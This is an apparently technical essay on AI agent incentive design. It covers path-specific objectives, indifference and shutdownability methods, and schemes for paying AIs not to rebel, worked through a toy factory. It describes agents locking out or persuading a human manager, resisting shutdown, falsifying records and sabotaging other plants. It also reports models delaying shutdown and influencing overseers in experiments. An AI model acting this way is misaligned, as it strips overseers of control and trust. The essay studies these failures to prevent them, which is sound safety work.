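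Recent work still relies on these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and *MONA* (2025) applies the control test to an agent that optimises one step at a time.

### Path-specific objectives

In the supplier example, the agent's action affects the manager's choice, which in turn affects output. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the first effect from the agent's calculation. The agent can still influence the manager, but it gets no credit for doing so.

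The method is meant for "delicate state", a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. There may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs, and even if there were, the designers might not be the right people to write it. The obstacle can also be legal, as when a trading agent may not lawfully aim at a particular price, or practical, as when an agent that can tamper with its own reward mechanism can escape any penalty for tampering.

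To score an action a, the agent first works out what people would do if it took some default action, written ā. It then works out what would happen if it took action a while people behaved in that default way, and averages over chance:

E[Y(a, H(ā))].

H(ā) is people's behaviour under the default, and Y(a, H(ā)) is the output when the agent does a and people do H(ā). In a task with many steps, the agent also assumes some fixed policy for its own later decisions, so it evaluates only one decision at a time.

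The designers need an estimate of H(ā), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. A policy baseline simulates how people would behave if the agent followed some trusted policy, such as sending the manager the same plain report every day. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulator. A state baseline uses a rule for how people's behaviour tends to change. The crudest option is a fixed state, which assumes that people will stay as they are now. In all three cases, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is scoring, because that would restore the link between action and behaviour that the designers had cut.

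### Interlocks and lock-outs

In the original factory, the designers could hold fixed either the manager's orders or the effect of those orders on output. The table shows the mean-variance score of the imagined output in each case, with λ = 0.05 as before. Persuade means talking the manager into permanently high orders.

| Action | Ordinary score | Split score | Orders fixed | Orders and their effect fixed |
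|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75 | 95 | 75 | 75 |
| Buffer | 77.75 | 97.75 | 77.75 | 77.75 |
| Lock-out | 94 | 94 | 94 | 74 |
| Both | 96.75 | 96.75 | 96.75 | 76.75 |
| Persuade | 114 | 114 | 74 | 74 |

Scoring the agent as if the orders were fixed removes the gain from persuasion, including the part that came from a higher average, which the split risk measure did not remove. It doesn't protect the manager from Lock-out. A manager without access to the ordering system can still give orders, but they no longer reach the machines. The agent can therefore assume that the orders never change and still gain 19 points by blocking them. It won't block the manager's access only if it also treats the effect of the orders as fixed.

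Extending that treatment to everything people do would cause a different problem. Suppose an operator occasionally enters a wrong setting, which an interlock would block. If the designers fix only the operator's behaviour, the agent counts the accidents that the interlock would prevent and installs it. If they also fix the effect of that behaviour on output, the interlock seems to prevent nothing, so the agent doesn't install it. An interlock and a lock-out look the same in an influence diagram because each stops a person's action from affecting the output. The designers therefore have to decide that the manager's orders should affect the output and the operator's mistakes should not, and then draw the two as separate nodes.

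### Barging, recommending and stability

Farquhar and colleagues first tried their method on a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1. The short path brings 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent that calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does expects no reward from the short path, so it takes the long one.

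The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. In another version, it acted at random one time in ten and sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, which was now clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 under a scoring rule that deducts 11 for barging. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. But the agent would have no reason, by the same calculation, to pull the person out of the river.

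Their second experiment used a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. Small neural networks choose which of ten types of article to show to ten types of user, and earn a reward for each click. Users who click come back more often, and users grow more interested in the types of article they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful, which favours networks that make their users more predictable.

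Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and allowed the agent to influence their loyalty, reasoning that a service may win users by being good but shouldn't reshape their tastes. When choosing which networks to copy, they calculated each network's score with preferences set to their default. Over 100 random seeds, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

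Users' preferences still drifted, although the networks no longer gained by changing them. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster because users saw the same topics repeatedly.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Removing a control incentive makes people safe only if their behaviour is stable, and in the simulation it was not. A single counterexample can show that something is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove stability in general. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, whereas a manager who gets all information about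 the plant from one agent is under pressure from only one direction.

### Adding a risk measure

Farquhar and colleagues' agents maximise an average. A risk-averse version would need several changes, and nobody has yet tested one.

The definition of the objective is the first thing to change. Formally, a path-specific objective is the difference that an action makes compared with the default. That doesn't matter for an average, since subtracting the default's average lowers every action's score by the same amount. But suppose that Plain is the default and the agent applies the mean-variance score to the difference in output on each day. Plain makes no difference and scores 0. Buffer changes output by −1 − W/2, which has an average of −1 and a variance of 25, so it scores −2.25. The agent would refuse to hold spare stock because the benefit of the stock varies from day to day, even though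 the stock makes output steadier. To avoid this, the designers must apply the risk measure to the imagined output itself:

ρ(Y(a, H(ā))).

The agent also needs more information than before, because CVaR depends on the distribution of the total reward. It can add up the averages of separate rewards, but not their CVaRs. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (2024) gives a method for maximising CVaR in an influence diagram. The method assumes that the probability of every possible total is available, so it works with a diagram that has a single utility node. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) also covers CVaR and adds limits on risk. Both methods are for ordinary diagrams, but in principle designers could run them on a diagram with a link removed.

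The default must now include the spread of people's behaviour as well as a typical case. Suppose spare stock costs 1 unit and halves the noise from the volatile supplier. If the manager chooses evenly between the suppliers, the stock raises the score from 90 to 96.5. But if the designers fixed the default at yesterday's state, when the manager used the steady supplier, the agent would expect no noise and would not buy the stock. A fixed state may be good enough for a risk-neutral agent, but it can leave out the risks that a cautious agent should prepare for.

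The agent must also keep any link between people's behaviour and nature. When the manager reacts to deliveries, so that output is always 130 or 70, the split risk measure gives the agent a reason either to make sure that the manager reads the delivery report or to lock the manager out. If the agent assumes that the manager will react to each delivery as under the default, it gains nothing from making sure the report is read. It still gains from locking the manager out, unless the designers also fix the effect of the orders. With both fixed, Plain scores 55, Lock-out 54 and Buffer 67.75. This method works only if the simulation pairs each delivery with the manager's reaction to it. Drawing the two separately would lower the variance from 900 to 500 and make the agent less careful than it should be.

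### Indifference to one particular event

An older family of designs makes an agent indifferent to one event, such as someone switching it off. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns a reward for serving drinks to people with wristbands. The robot soon gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

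One remedy is to reward the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change that, so it goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. In another version, the reward for serving drinks counts only for the one per cent of customers whose ID a human checks at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to make an agent act as if an event could never happen, by giving it the same reward if the event occurs, whatever it does. Such an agent would bet against the event at any odds.

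Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gets a similar result by changing which outcomes the agent compares. His agent prefers one course of events to another only if it is shut down at the same time in both. It picks at random between courses of different lengths, even if one of them is improved. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, so the agent allows shutdown.

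The same idea would apply to the supplier example. Suppose the agent compared two outcomes only if the manager used the same supplier in both. Persuasion would then lower its score from 80 to 79 with the volatile supplier and from 100 to 99 with the steady one, so the agent would not try to persuade the manager, as long as the manager might still pick either supplier afterwards. Thornley credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with pointing out that such preferences could be useful beyond shutdown, but this use is untested.

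*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports an experiment on shutdown with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were trained with a reward that falls each time they repeat the same length of time before shutdown. They were then given 500 problems in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every given length. Untrained, Qwen chose the delay with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training roughly halved both figures, to 0.30 and 0.23. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, the rate at which it influenced a human overseer to gain time fell from 91 to 47 per cent. An agent with exactly the intended preferences would never have given up score to influence the overseer.

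Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the reasoning behind these agents. He compares them to a tax-dodger who argues that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely. In one small grid world, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect another coin. An agent with Thornley's preferences presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

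Thornley replies to an older version of this argument that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers paying and staying safe to not paying and getting caught. His agent has no such preference between courses of different lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. But the people who rely on the agent do have that preference, and the lost coins are a cost to them. Similarly, in the factory case, a manager who doesn't know that one supplier is volatile would benefit from being told, but an agent that ignores its influence on the manager's choice has no more reason to give honest advice than a slanted sales pitch.

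### Influence as a side effect

Removing a link from the agent's calculation may also leave its behaviour unchanged. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game that matches a new player with a strong opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, attributes the loss to the opponent's weapon, and buys one. To discourage such matches, the designers tell the agent to predict purchases as if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

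This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one, because the player learns the same skills from either match. It can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace. Losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one, so the players who have learned about maces are always the ones who have come to overrate them. The agent has no data on players who have learned about maces but still rank the weapons equally, so it can't tell whether the ranking or the knowledge drives purchases. If it assumes that the knowledge does, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference and the agent goes on promoting the mace.

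More data would not necessarily help. A few unusual players, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, might learn about maces without changing their ranking, and the agent might then base its treatment of everyone on them. Armstrong and Gorman expect that when the fixed variable overlaps with others in this way, the agent will generally either keep manipulating people or become unpredictable.

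The same could happen in the factory. Suppose a detailed supply report helps the manager plan but also scares them away from the volatile supplier. If every manager who gets the report switches suppliers, the agent can't tell whether output becomes steadier because of better planning or the switch. It may attribute the steadier output to planning and therefore send alarming reports, even though it is supposed to ignore its effect on the manager's choice of supplier.

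In a reply, researchers who had worked on the control test agreed that an agent may still influence something it has no control incentive over. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to stress the difference between having such an incentive and having influence. Armstrong answered that the danger goes further, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence something either as a means or as a side effect.

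Koen Holtman, who also replied to Armstrong and Gorman, gave a simple example in which the method still helps. A website suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves after the first one that doesn't appeal. Posts about cats get a click half the time. The first panda post gets a click only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who clicks on it becomes hooked and will click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. If the agent assumes the user's tastes will not change, it values the panda posts at only about 0.66 clicks and shows cats. The method works here because the agent knows how likely users are to click on a panda post before they become hooked.

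Thornley gives an example of a side effect in a shutdown problem. An agent that wants only paperclips builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its off switch. The agent isn't trying to stop anyone from pressing the switch, and would have left it alone if it had been somewhere else. Thornley suggests installing several switches in different places, so that the agent is very unlikely to block all of them by accident. This is sensible for switches, but it is harder to see an equivalent for a manager's opinions.

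### What experiments can't measure

If an effect takes only one step, designers can measure it by experiment. In the supplier example, they could assign suppliers at random, let the agent try its sales pitch on only some days, and record output under each combination.

Scoring the agent this way can become impossible over several steps. Suppose the agent's action changes the stock level, and stock affects tomorrow's output both directly and through the manager, who orders more when the shelves look empty. The agent is supposed to count only the direct effect. To find the right score, the designers would need to see a day on which the machines draw on the new stock level while the manager responds to the old one. Setting the stock level by experiment can't produce such a day, because the machines and the manager always face the same stock level.

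Farquhar and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions, a simulator can get around this by running the same day twice with the same random events and combining the two runs. The agent's score then depends on how well the simulator represents the manager, which ordinary trials in the factory can't fully check.

### Planning with a false picture of people

An agent that assumes people will not react to it can make bad plans. Suppose the factory agent can run the machines faster, which adds 5 units of output but alarms the manager, who then cuts production by 20 every day. If the designers have the agent score plans with both the manager's orders and their effect fixed at the usual odds, it expects output to average 105 with a variance of 500, for a score of 80. The best of its other options, Buffer, scores 77.75 on that basis. The agent therefore speeds up the machines, ignoring the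 manager's reaction even though it is a sign that something is wrong, and actual output averages 85.

How bad the plans are depends on what the agent assumes. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) compare two indifference methods for an agent that may receive an instruction to shut down. Under utility indifference, the agent first acts as if the instruction will never come, so it doesn't prepare for shutdown and may create helper agents that nobody can switch off. Under causal indifference, the agent ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes but plans for both cases, so it has a reason to keep its helpers under control. Causal indifference is a special case of a path-specific objective.

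The difference resembles the one between a fixed-state default and a default with the right spread. In both cases the agent has to take seriously the possibility that people will do something unwelcome, but ignore its own power to make that more or less likely. Carey and Everitt still find that both methods depend on an extra assumption that an indifferent agent will leave the human vigilant enough to give the instruction when it is needed. Such an agent gains nothing by distracting its overseer or by keeping the overseer well informed.

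### Choosing the default

Since the agent prepares for how people would behave under the default policy, a poor default leads to poor preparations. Suppose last year's agent nagged the manager into always using the steady supplier, and the designers take that agent as the default policy. The new agent assumes the manager will use the steady supplier whatever the agent does, so it stops nagging, to save 1 unit, and holds no spare stock. The manager drifts back to an even split, and the true score is 90. Spare stock would have raised it to 96.5.

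Using people's current behaviour as the default has the opposite fault, because it includes any changes the agent has already caused. Once the agent has sped up the machines and the manager has cut production, this default treats the cut as permanent. Slowing the machines would then seem to lose 5 units without recovering any of the lost production.

A default of doing nothing is no more neutral if people already depend on the agent. If the agent stopped running the factory, the manager would probably rush in to operate it by hand, and the agent would then plan its ordinary work around a manager in the middle of an emergency. (Impact penalties need a default as well and run into similar trouble.)

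The default policy can be useful even if it would be a bad way to behave. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, checking every ID would annoy the customers and give the robot a score of −1, but it works well as a standard for deciding who should get a drink. A more serious limitation they point out is that people can't use a hypothetical event to control the agent. If the staff took away a rowdy adult's wristband, the robot would keep serving that customer, because its reward depends on the wristband that an ID check would have produced.

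## Taking outside noise out of the agent's score

An agent that plans using false beliefs about people can misjudge how they will react. Designers can avoid this by keeping the agent's beliefs accurate and instead changing its score so that variation caused by other people doesn't affect it. The agent then has no reason to prevent that variation. Employers face a similar problem when they pay salespeople by results, because a bad year for the whole industry cuts the pay of people who did nothing wrong.

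One way to do this is to compare each day's output with what it would have been under default behaviour, given the same deliveries and the same orders from the manager. Another is to subtract only the manager's effect on output. The table applies the mean-variance score (λ = 0.05) to both measures, with Plain as the default. Persuade means talking the manager into permanently high orders, and Seize suppliers means taking over the firms that deliver to the plant.

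| Action | Difference from Plain | Score | Output minus the manager's effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 100 + W | 95 |
| Buffer | −1 − W/2 | −2.25 | 99 + W/2 | 97.75 |
| Lock-out | −1 − H | −21 | 99 + W | 94 |
| Both | −2 − W/2 − H | −23.25 | 98 + W/2 | 96.75 |
| Persuade | 19 − H | −1 | 99 + W | 94 |
| Seize suppliers | −2 − W | −7 | 98 | 98 |

### Scoring the difference the agent makes

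An agent that scores only the difference from Plain leaves the manager alone. Lock-out raises output by 19 on days when the manager would have cut production and lowers it by 21 on days when the manager would have raised it. These differences have a variance of 400, so the agent deducts 20 points, whereas the ordinary score added 20 points for the same action because it made output steadier. In general, eliminating independent noise of variance σ² raises the ordinary score by λσ² but lowers the new one by the same amount.

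The same reversal rules out the spare stock, whose benefit varies from day to day. CVaR gives the same ranking, with 0 for Plain, −6 for Buffer and −21 for Lock-out.

This agent treats stabilizing the plant and disrupting it as equally bad. A free change that eliminated the supply swings would score −5, and so would a free change that doubled them. The firm wanted a risk-averse agent in order to protect its output, but this agent is cautious only about acting.

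The agent's restraint also preserves the default, whatever it is. If the plant's manager had no access to the ordering system by default, restoring access would change output by 1 + H and score −19, so the agent would keep the manager out.

Another difficulty is that an action may change the noise itself. Suppose that any action other than Plain slightly shifts the timing of the manager's day, so the orders come out differently but with the same odds. The difference from Plain then includes two independent sets of orders, with a combined variance of 800, and each of these actions loses 40 points. The agent would do nothing unless it expected to gain more than 40 units of output, even though the manager would be as predictable as before.

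### Turning down a better supplier

Philosophers have studied the same preference in people who give to charity. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call it difference-making risk aversion. A donor with this preference may split a gift between two charities, even though one is better on average, to reduce the chance that the gift does no good. Greaves and colleagues argue that the preference conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better.

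Their first argument uses a coin flip. If the agent does nothing, the world's value will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A makes it 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Option B makes it 10 on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is a small positive number. Each option gives a 50% chance of 10, but the other outcome is 20 under A and 20 + x under B, so anyone who cares only about the state of the world should choose B. However, A adds 10 for certain, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. An agent whose utility is the square root of the difference it makes chooses A for any x below 20.

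B stochastically dominates A, meaning it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. An ordinary risk-averse agent whose utility rises with value never chooses a dominated option.

The factory agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a new supplier's deliveries would run long exactly when the current supplier's run short, and would also add 1 unit to output every day. Output would be 101 − W + H, which has the same spread as before and a higher average. The firm should accept the offer, however much or little it dislikes risk. But the difference from Plain is 1 − 2W, which has a variance of 400, so the offer scores −19 and the agent turns it down.

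A possible repair is to compare outcomes by rank, matching the worst outcome of an action with the worst outcome of the default, the second worst with the second worst, and so on. The new supplier then improves every rank by 1 and scores 1, and reshuffling the manager's orders makes no difference. Lock-out still loses, at −11. Unfortunately, Buffer also loses, at −2.25. It raises the worst outcome from 70 to 74 but lowers the second worst from 90 to 84.

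The second argument from Greaves and colleagues concerns several agents. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky one, which saves either none or four. The risky projects are linked so that if both choose them, exactly one succeeds. Each risky project has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.05 it scores 1.8, and each person chooses the safe project if x is below 0.2. Together they achieve 4 − 2x, when they would have saved four lives for certain if both had chosen the risky project.

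People who care only about the state of the world can also end up with a worse result than they could have had, for example because they have false beliefs about each other's plans. Greaves and colleagues point out that Rio and Renzo fail for a different reason, which is that each is concerned with their own contribution. Two people who maximise the same expected utility and agree on the probabilities always have a stable way to avoid this failure, since neither gains by departing from the plan that is best overall. Greaves and colleagues do not consider the argument watertight, and acknowledge that scoring a group on the difference its members make together would solve the problem within the group. But they ask why the group should include only Rio and Renzo.

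A firm that owns both agents can respond by scoring all its plants together. *Better difference-making views* contains the objection that inaction has no special status if only consequences matter, but the firm may have good reason to trust the default after watching the plant run under it for years. Defenders of difference-making add that we often know our own effects better than we know the state of the world, so limiting the risk in those effects can be a sensible working rule.

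These replies give designers some reason to want an agent that is reluctant to act. But they don't help the firm that has lost a better supplier, and scoring the plants together would not make the agents hold spare stock.

### Subtracting only the manager's effect

Subtracting only H from the agent's output leaves W in the score, so the agent still has a reason to hold stock. Buffer then scores 97.75, ahead of Plain and well ahead of Lock-out. Scoring the agent on its difference from Plain would subtract W as well as H (and the constant 100), leaving it no supply risk to reduce.

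This benchmark also removes the motive for persuasion, which the split risk measure left in place. The agent gets no credit for effects that come through the manager's orders, so Persuade scores 94 instead of 114. This also removes the agent's reason to send the manager an honest forecast. Seize suppliers still beats Buffer by a quarter of a unit, because the benchmark does nothing about control over supply.

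Economists have long studied scores of this kind as relative performance evaluation. Holmström's *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016) states the underlying rule, the informativeness principle, which is that pay should depend on anything informative about what the worker chose to do, and on nothing else. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that using this information helps because knowing more about what workers did reduces their risk, and so reduces the extra pay they need for bearing it. In the factory, risk makes Plain worth 25 points less to the agent before the subtraction and 5 points less after it.

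Comparing workers with each other is useful only for getting this information. Holmström's earlier *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that competition has no value of its own. Firms still often neglect the principle. VoxEU notes that they often don't index chief executives' bonuses to the performance of other firms in the industry, so an oil executive may get a larger bonus simply because the oil price rose.

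Holmström also describes a balance between incentives and risk, which suggests giving the agent a smaller share of output instead of subtracting anything. In the factory this would make matters worse. With λ = 0.05, the agent gains from locking the manager out once its share exceeds 5 per cent, but it gains from keeping spare stock only once its share exceeds about 27 per cent. A share between the two would therefore remove the precaution and keep the lock-out.

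The subtraction is exact only because the manager's orders and the deliveries are added together. Magill and Quinzii (2006) point out that the usual advice to "factor out" a common shock comes from examples with additive shocks. Suppose instead that the manager scales production up or down by 20 per cent, so that output is (100 + W)(1 + h), where h is +0.2 or −0.2. Subtracting 100h leaves 100 + W + Wh, and the last term still depends on the manager. Plain then scores 94.8. If Lock-out lowered output by only 0.1, it would score 94.9, so the agent would choose it and shut the manager out.

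### Insurance and moral hazard

Subtracting H amounts to the firm insuring the agent, free of charge, against swings caused by its manager. The firm bears those swings, which it chose.

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished buying insurance from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, and self-protection, which makes it less likely. Keeping spare stock is a form of self-insurance, and locking the manager out is close to self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can weaken or strengthen the motive for self-protection, depending on whether the premium reflects the precautions.

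The premium must exclude human-caused variance to protect the manager. Suppose the firm charged the agent 0.01 units of output for each unit of that variance. The premium would be 4 units under Plain and zero under Lock-out, so Plain would score 91 and Lock-out 94, and the agent would shut the manager out to avoid the premium.

A premium that ignores precautions causes moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Suppose the firm also takes the losses from an operator's wrong settings, which average 0.9 units a day, out of the agent's score. The split risk measure counts that average, so the agent would give up 0.5 units for an interlock, but it would give up nothing once the losses were removed.

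Insurers often deal with moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. If the firm similarly subtracted only 90 per cent of people's effects, the manager's orders would lose the agent 0.2 points, too little to justify a lock-out that loses it 1. But the agent would also undervalue preventing serious accidents. Preventing the one-in-a-thousand fire, for example, would be worth only about 0.49 units a day to it, less than the average loss of 0.9.

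### Measuring the manager's effect

The firm can subtract only what it can measure. Suppose its estimate of H contains an independent random error with variance v. The error lowers the score of Plain by 0.05v but doesn't affect the score of Lock-out, because everyone knows that a manager without access has no effect. The agent prefers Lock-out once v exceeds 20, which is a typical error of about 4.5 units in estimating an effect of 20. A manager whose influence on output is real but hard to trace would therefore be at risk of being locked out even if all records were honest.

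An agent that keeps the records can raise its score by falsifying them. If it attributes every short or long delivery to the manager, its score is 100, higher than any honest option in the table. If it also invents a further cut of 50 units a day, its score is 150, and the formula sets no upper limit. The measurements therefore have to come from someone the agent can't influence.

A firm with several plants under the same manager could avoid measuring H directly by subtracting the average output of the other plants from the agent's score. Magill and Quinzii note that, for suitable distributions of the shocks, this average contains all the information about the common shock that can be learned from the other plants. This subtraction also penalises Lock-out heavily, since the other plants still follow the manager's orders and the locked plant does not. But the agent gains a point for every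 unit it lowers the other plants' average, so it has a reason to sabotage them.

### Noise that every option shares

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) ignores some noise without anyone having to measure it. Its utility is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is its wealth and α (alpha) is its degree of risk aversion, so it tries to make the average of e^(−αw) as small as possible. If every option X carries the same independent noise N, then

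E[e^(−α(X + N))] = E[e^(−αX)] · E[e^(−αN)].

The last factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the factory, the choice between Plain and Buffer is the same whether the manager changes output by 20 or by 200. This only requires the noise to have the same distribution under each option. The reshuffled orders therefore don't affect a CARA agent's choice, although they paralyse an agent scored on the difference it makes.

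Forethought recommends this kind of risk aversion partly because trainers can tell whether an AI is choosing as intended without knowing how much it already owns or expects to receive. Only CARA and risk-neutral agents can be checked this way.

But CARA doesn't protect the manager, because Lock-out removes the noise and the other options don't. If the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², then E[e^(−αN)] = e^(α²σ²/2), so the noise is as bad for the agent as a sure loss of ασ²/2, and an option that removes it is worth that much more. With α = 0.1, this is 0.05σ², the same as the mean-variance penalty in the factory, so removing normally distributed orders with a variance of 400 would be worth 20 units. The manager's actual orders take only two values, and removing them is worth 13.25 units, still far more than the 1 unit that Lock-out costs.

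The amounts can be large for such an agent. In Forethought's running example, where α is 0.01 per dollar, the AI would pay up to $50 to remove noise with a standard deviation of $100, and up to $5,000 if the standard deviation were $1,000.

### Paying the agent to leave the noise alone

In their paper for Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill place no restriction on which sources of variance the AI may act to reduce. They aim to pay the AI enough that taking control isn't worth the risk. This works only if the AI thinks payment for cooperating is more likely than a successful rebellion.

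The calculation concerns the AI that would spend its pay on paperclips. This spending would have unpredictable long-run effects, which a takeover would largely avoid. Even a small purchase could change the timing of people's lives, and therefore which children are born, what jobs those children do and which companies they found.

Suppose that α is 0.01 per paperclip, and that rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of producing 1,000 extra paperclips and otherwise produces none. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive enough to make x paperclips with probability 51 per cent, and nothing otherwise. Since the highest possible utility is 1, it is easiest to compare how far each choice falls short of 1 on average:

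- Cooperating: 0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x)
- Rebelling: 0.5 + 0.5e^(−10)

Cooperating has the smaller shortfall once x exceeds about 392.95.

Long-run noise multiplies the shortfall by some factor M, except after a successful rebellion, when the AI is in control. The shortfall becomes (0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x))M for cooperating and 0.5M + 0.5e^(−10) for rebelling. However large M is, the AI prefers to cooperate if 0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x) is less than 0.5, which requires x to exceed 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18. So even unlimited noise raises the necessary payment by only 0.23 paperclips.

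The increase is this small because 1,000 paperclips already bring the AI within 0.00005 of its highest possible utility, so making the outcome more predictable can add almost no utility. A lock-out, by contrast, only removes noise and brings the agent no new resources. If a successful rebellion produced no extra paperclips, any payment would be enough without noise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 100, the AI would need about 49 paperclips, and with unlimited noise it would again need 393.18. The motive to reduce variance is therefore much stronger here, but the same payment is still enough, provided the AI remains more likely to receive it than to succeed in rebelling.

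That condition is harder to meet for small acts of control, which often succeed. Suppose the AI is certain that a lock-out would work but thinks payment is only 51 per cent likely. If the standard deviation is 100, it would need about 148 paperclips to cooperate. Above about 119, no payment would be enough. If the AI were also certain of being paid, a payment worth ασ²/2 would always suffice, so the firm may do better by making its promise more credible than by offering more.

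The calculation also assumes that the noise is the same after unpaid cooperation as after a failed rebellion. If the AI thinks payment is 51 per cent likely and the standard deviation after a failed rebellion is 100, no payment is enough once the standard deviation after unpaid cooperation is slightly more than 102. If the AI thinks payment is 99 per cent likely, that limit rises to about 297, so here too credibility makes the scheme robust. Failed rebellion might equally well be the noisier of the two, which would help.

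Payment doesn't require anyone to label or measure the sources of noise, but it has a cost in ordinary operation. To stop a CARA agent with α = 0.1 from choosing Lock-out in the factory, the firm would have to guarantee it 12.25 units a day, more than a tenth of the factory's output. Subtracting H from the agent's score removes the same motive at no average cost, if the firm can measure H accurately.

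In online discussion of the paper, critics objected that a sufficiently powerful AI would treat the existence of humans as a risk and be confident that it could remove that risk. Thornley agreed that payment would not restrain an extremely powerful AI, but he hopes that people can pay earlier, weaker systems to help align it. Those systems may be hard to tempt into rebelling, since an AI with α = 0.01 that is sure of a salary worth $800 has a utility of 0.9997 and would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 per cent.

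Another critic pointed out that the developer is also a source of variance. A mistake, a change of management or a political shift could end the payments at any time, and over many years these risks might add up to more than the one-off risk of getting caught while escaping. Thornley replied that the AI would act almost as if it cared only about the near future. At $10 a day, it would receive its next $400 within forty days, and anything beyond that would matter little to it. This reply assumes that the developer is reliable over those forty days and that escaping is risky. An AI that could easily and safely protect its next $400 from its developer's mistakes would still have a reason to do so.

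## Letting the agent reduce ignorance without influencing the answer

Some of the unpredictability that an agent would act to remove exists only because the agent lacks information. If the manager decided last night to cut production, the manager can predict today's orders but the agent can't. The agent could fix this by learning what the manager decided, without restricting anyone. One design based on this idea makes the agent cautious about what it doesn't know and lets it learn, but tries to stop it from changing what it is learning about.

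### Chance and ignorance

Chance is spread that remains however much the agent knows, like the next roll of a fair die. Ignorance is spread that information would remove, like the value of a card lying face down. (The technical terms are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

Suppose the factory installs a machine that either adds 10 units to output every day or subtracts 10, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. Deliveries still randomly add or subtract 10 each day. Leaving the manager's orders aside, each source contributes a variance of 100 on the first day. Over ten days, good and bad deliveries partly cancel, so they contribute 10 × 100 = 1,000 to the variance of the total. The machine's effect never changes, so it raises or lowers the total by 100 and contributes 100² = 10,000. The agent can remove this larger part by observing output. On half of all days, the machine and the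 deliveries change output in the same direction, and an output of 120 or 80 shows which effect the machine has. The probability that the agent still doesn't know after five days is 1 in 32.

The law of total variance separates chance from ignorance, as it separated supply from people. If M is the unknown fact, E[Var(Y|M)] is the variance in Y due to chance, and Var(E[Y|M]) is the part due to ignorance.

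Learning agents often estimate the variance due to chance and the variance due to ignorance with an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts an average and a variance. The average of the predicted variances estimates chance. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the variance of the predicted averages estimates ignorance. If five networks predict average outputs of 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, each with a variance of 100, the estimates are 100 for chance and 8 for ignorance.

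A Bayesian model does the same job with a probability distribution over the weights of a single network. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, also feed the network a random input to represent chance. They draw one set of weights, run the network many times with different random inputs, and then repeat with new weights. They attribute the spread in outputs within a set of weights to chance and the spread between sets to ignorance.

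### Caution about only one of them

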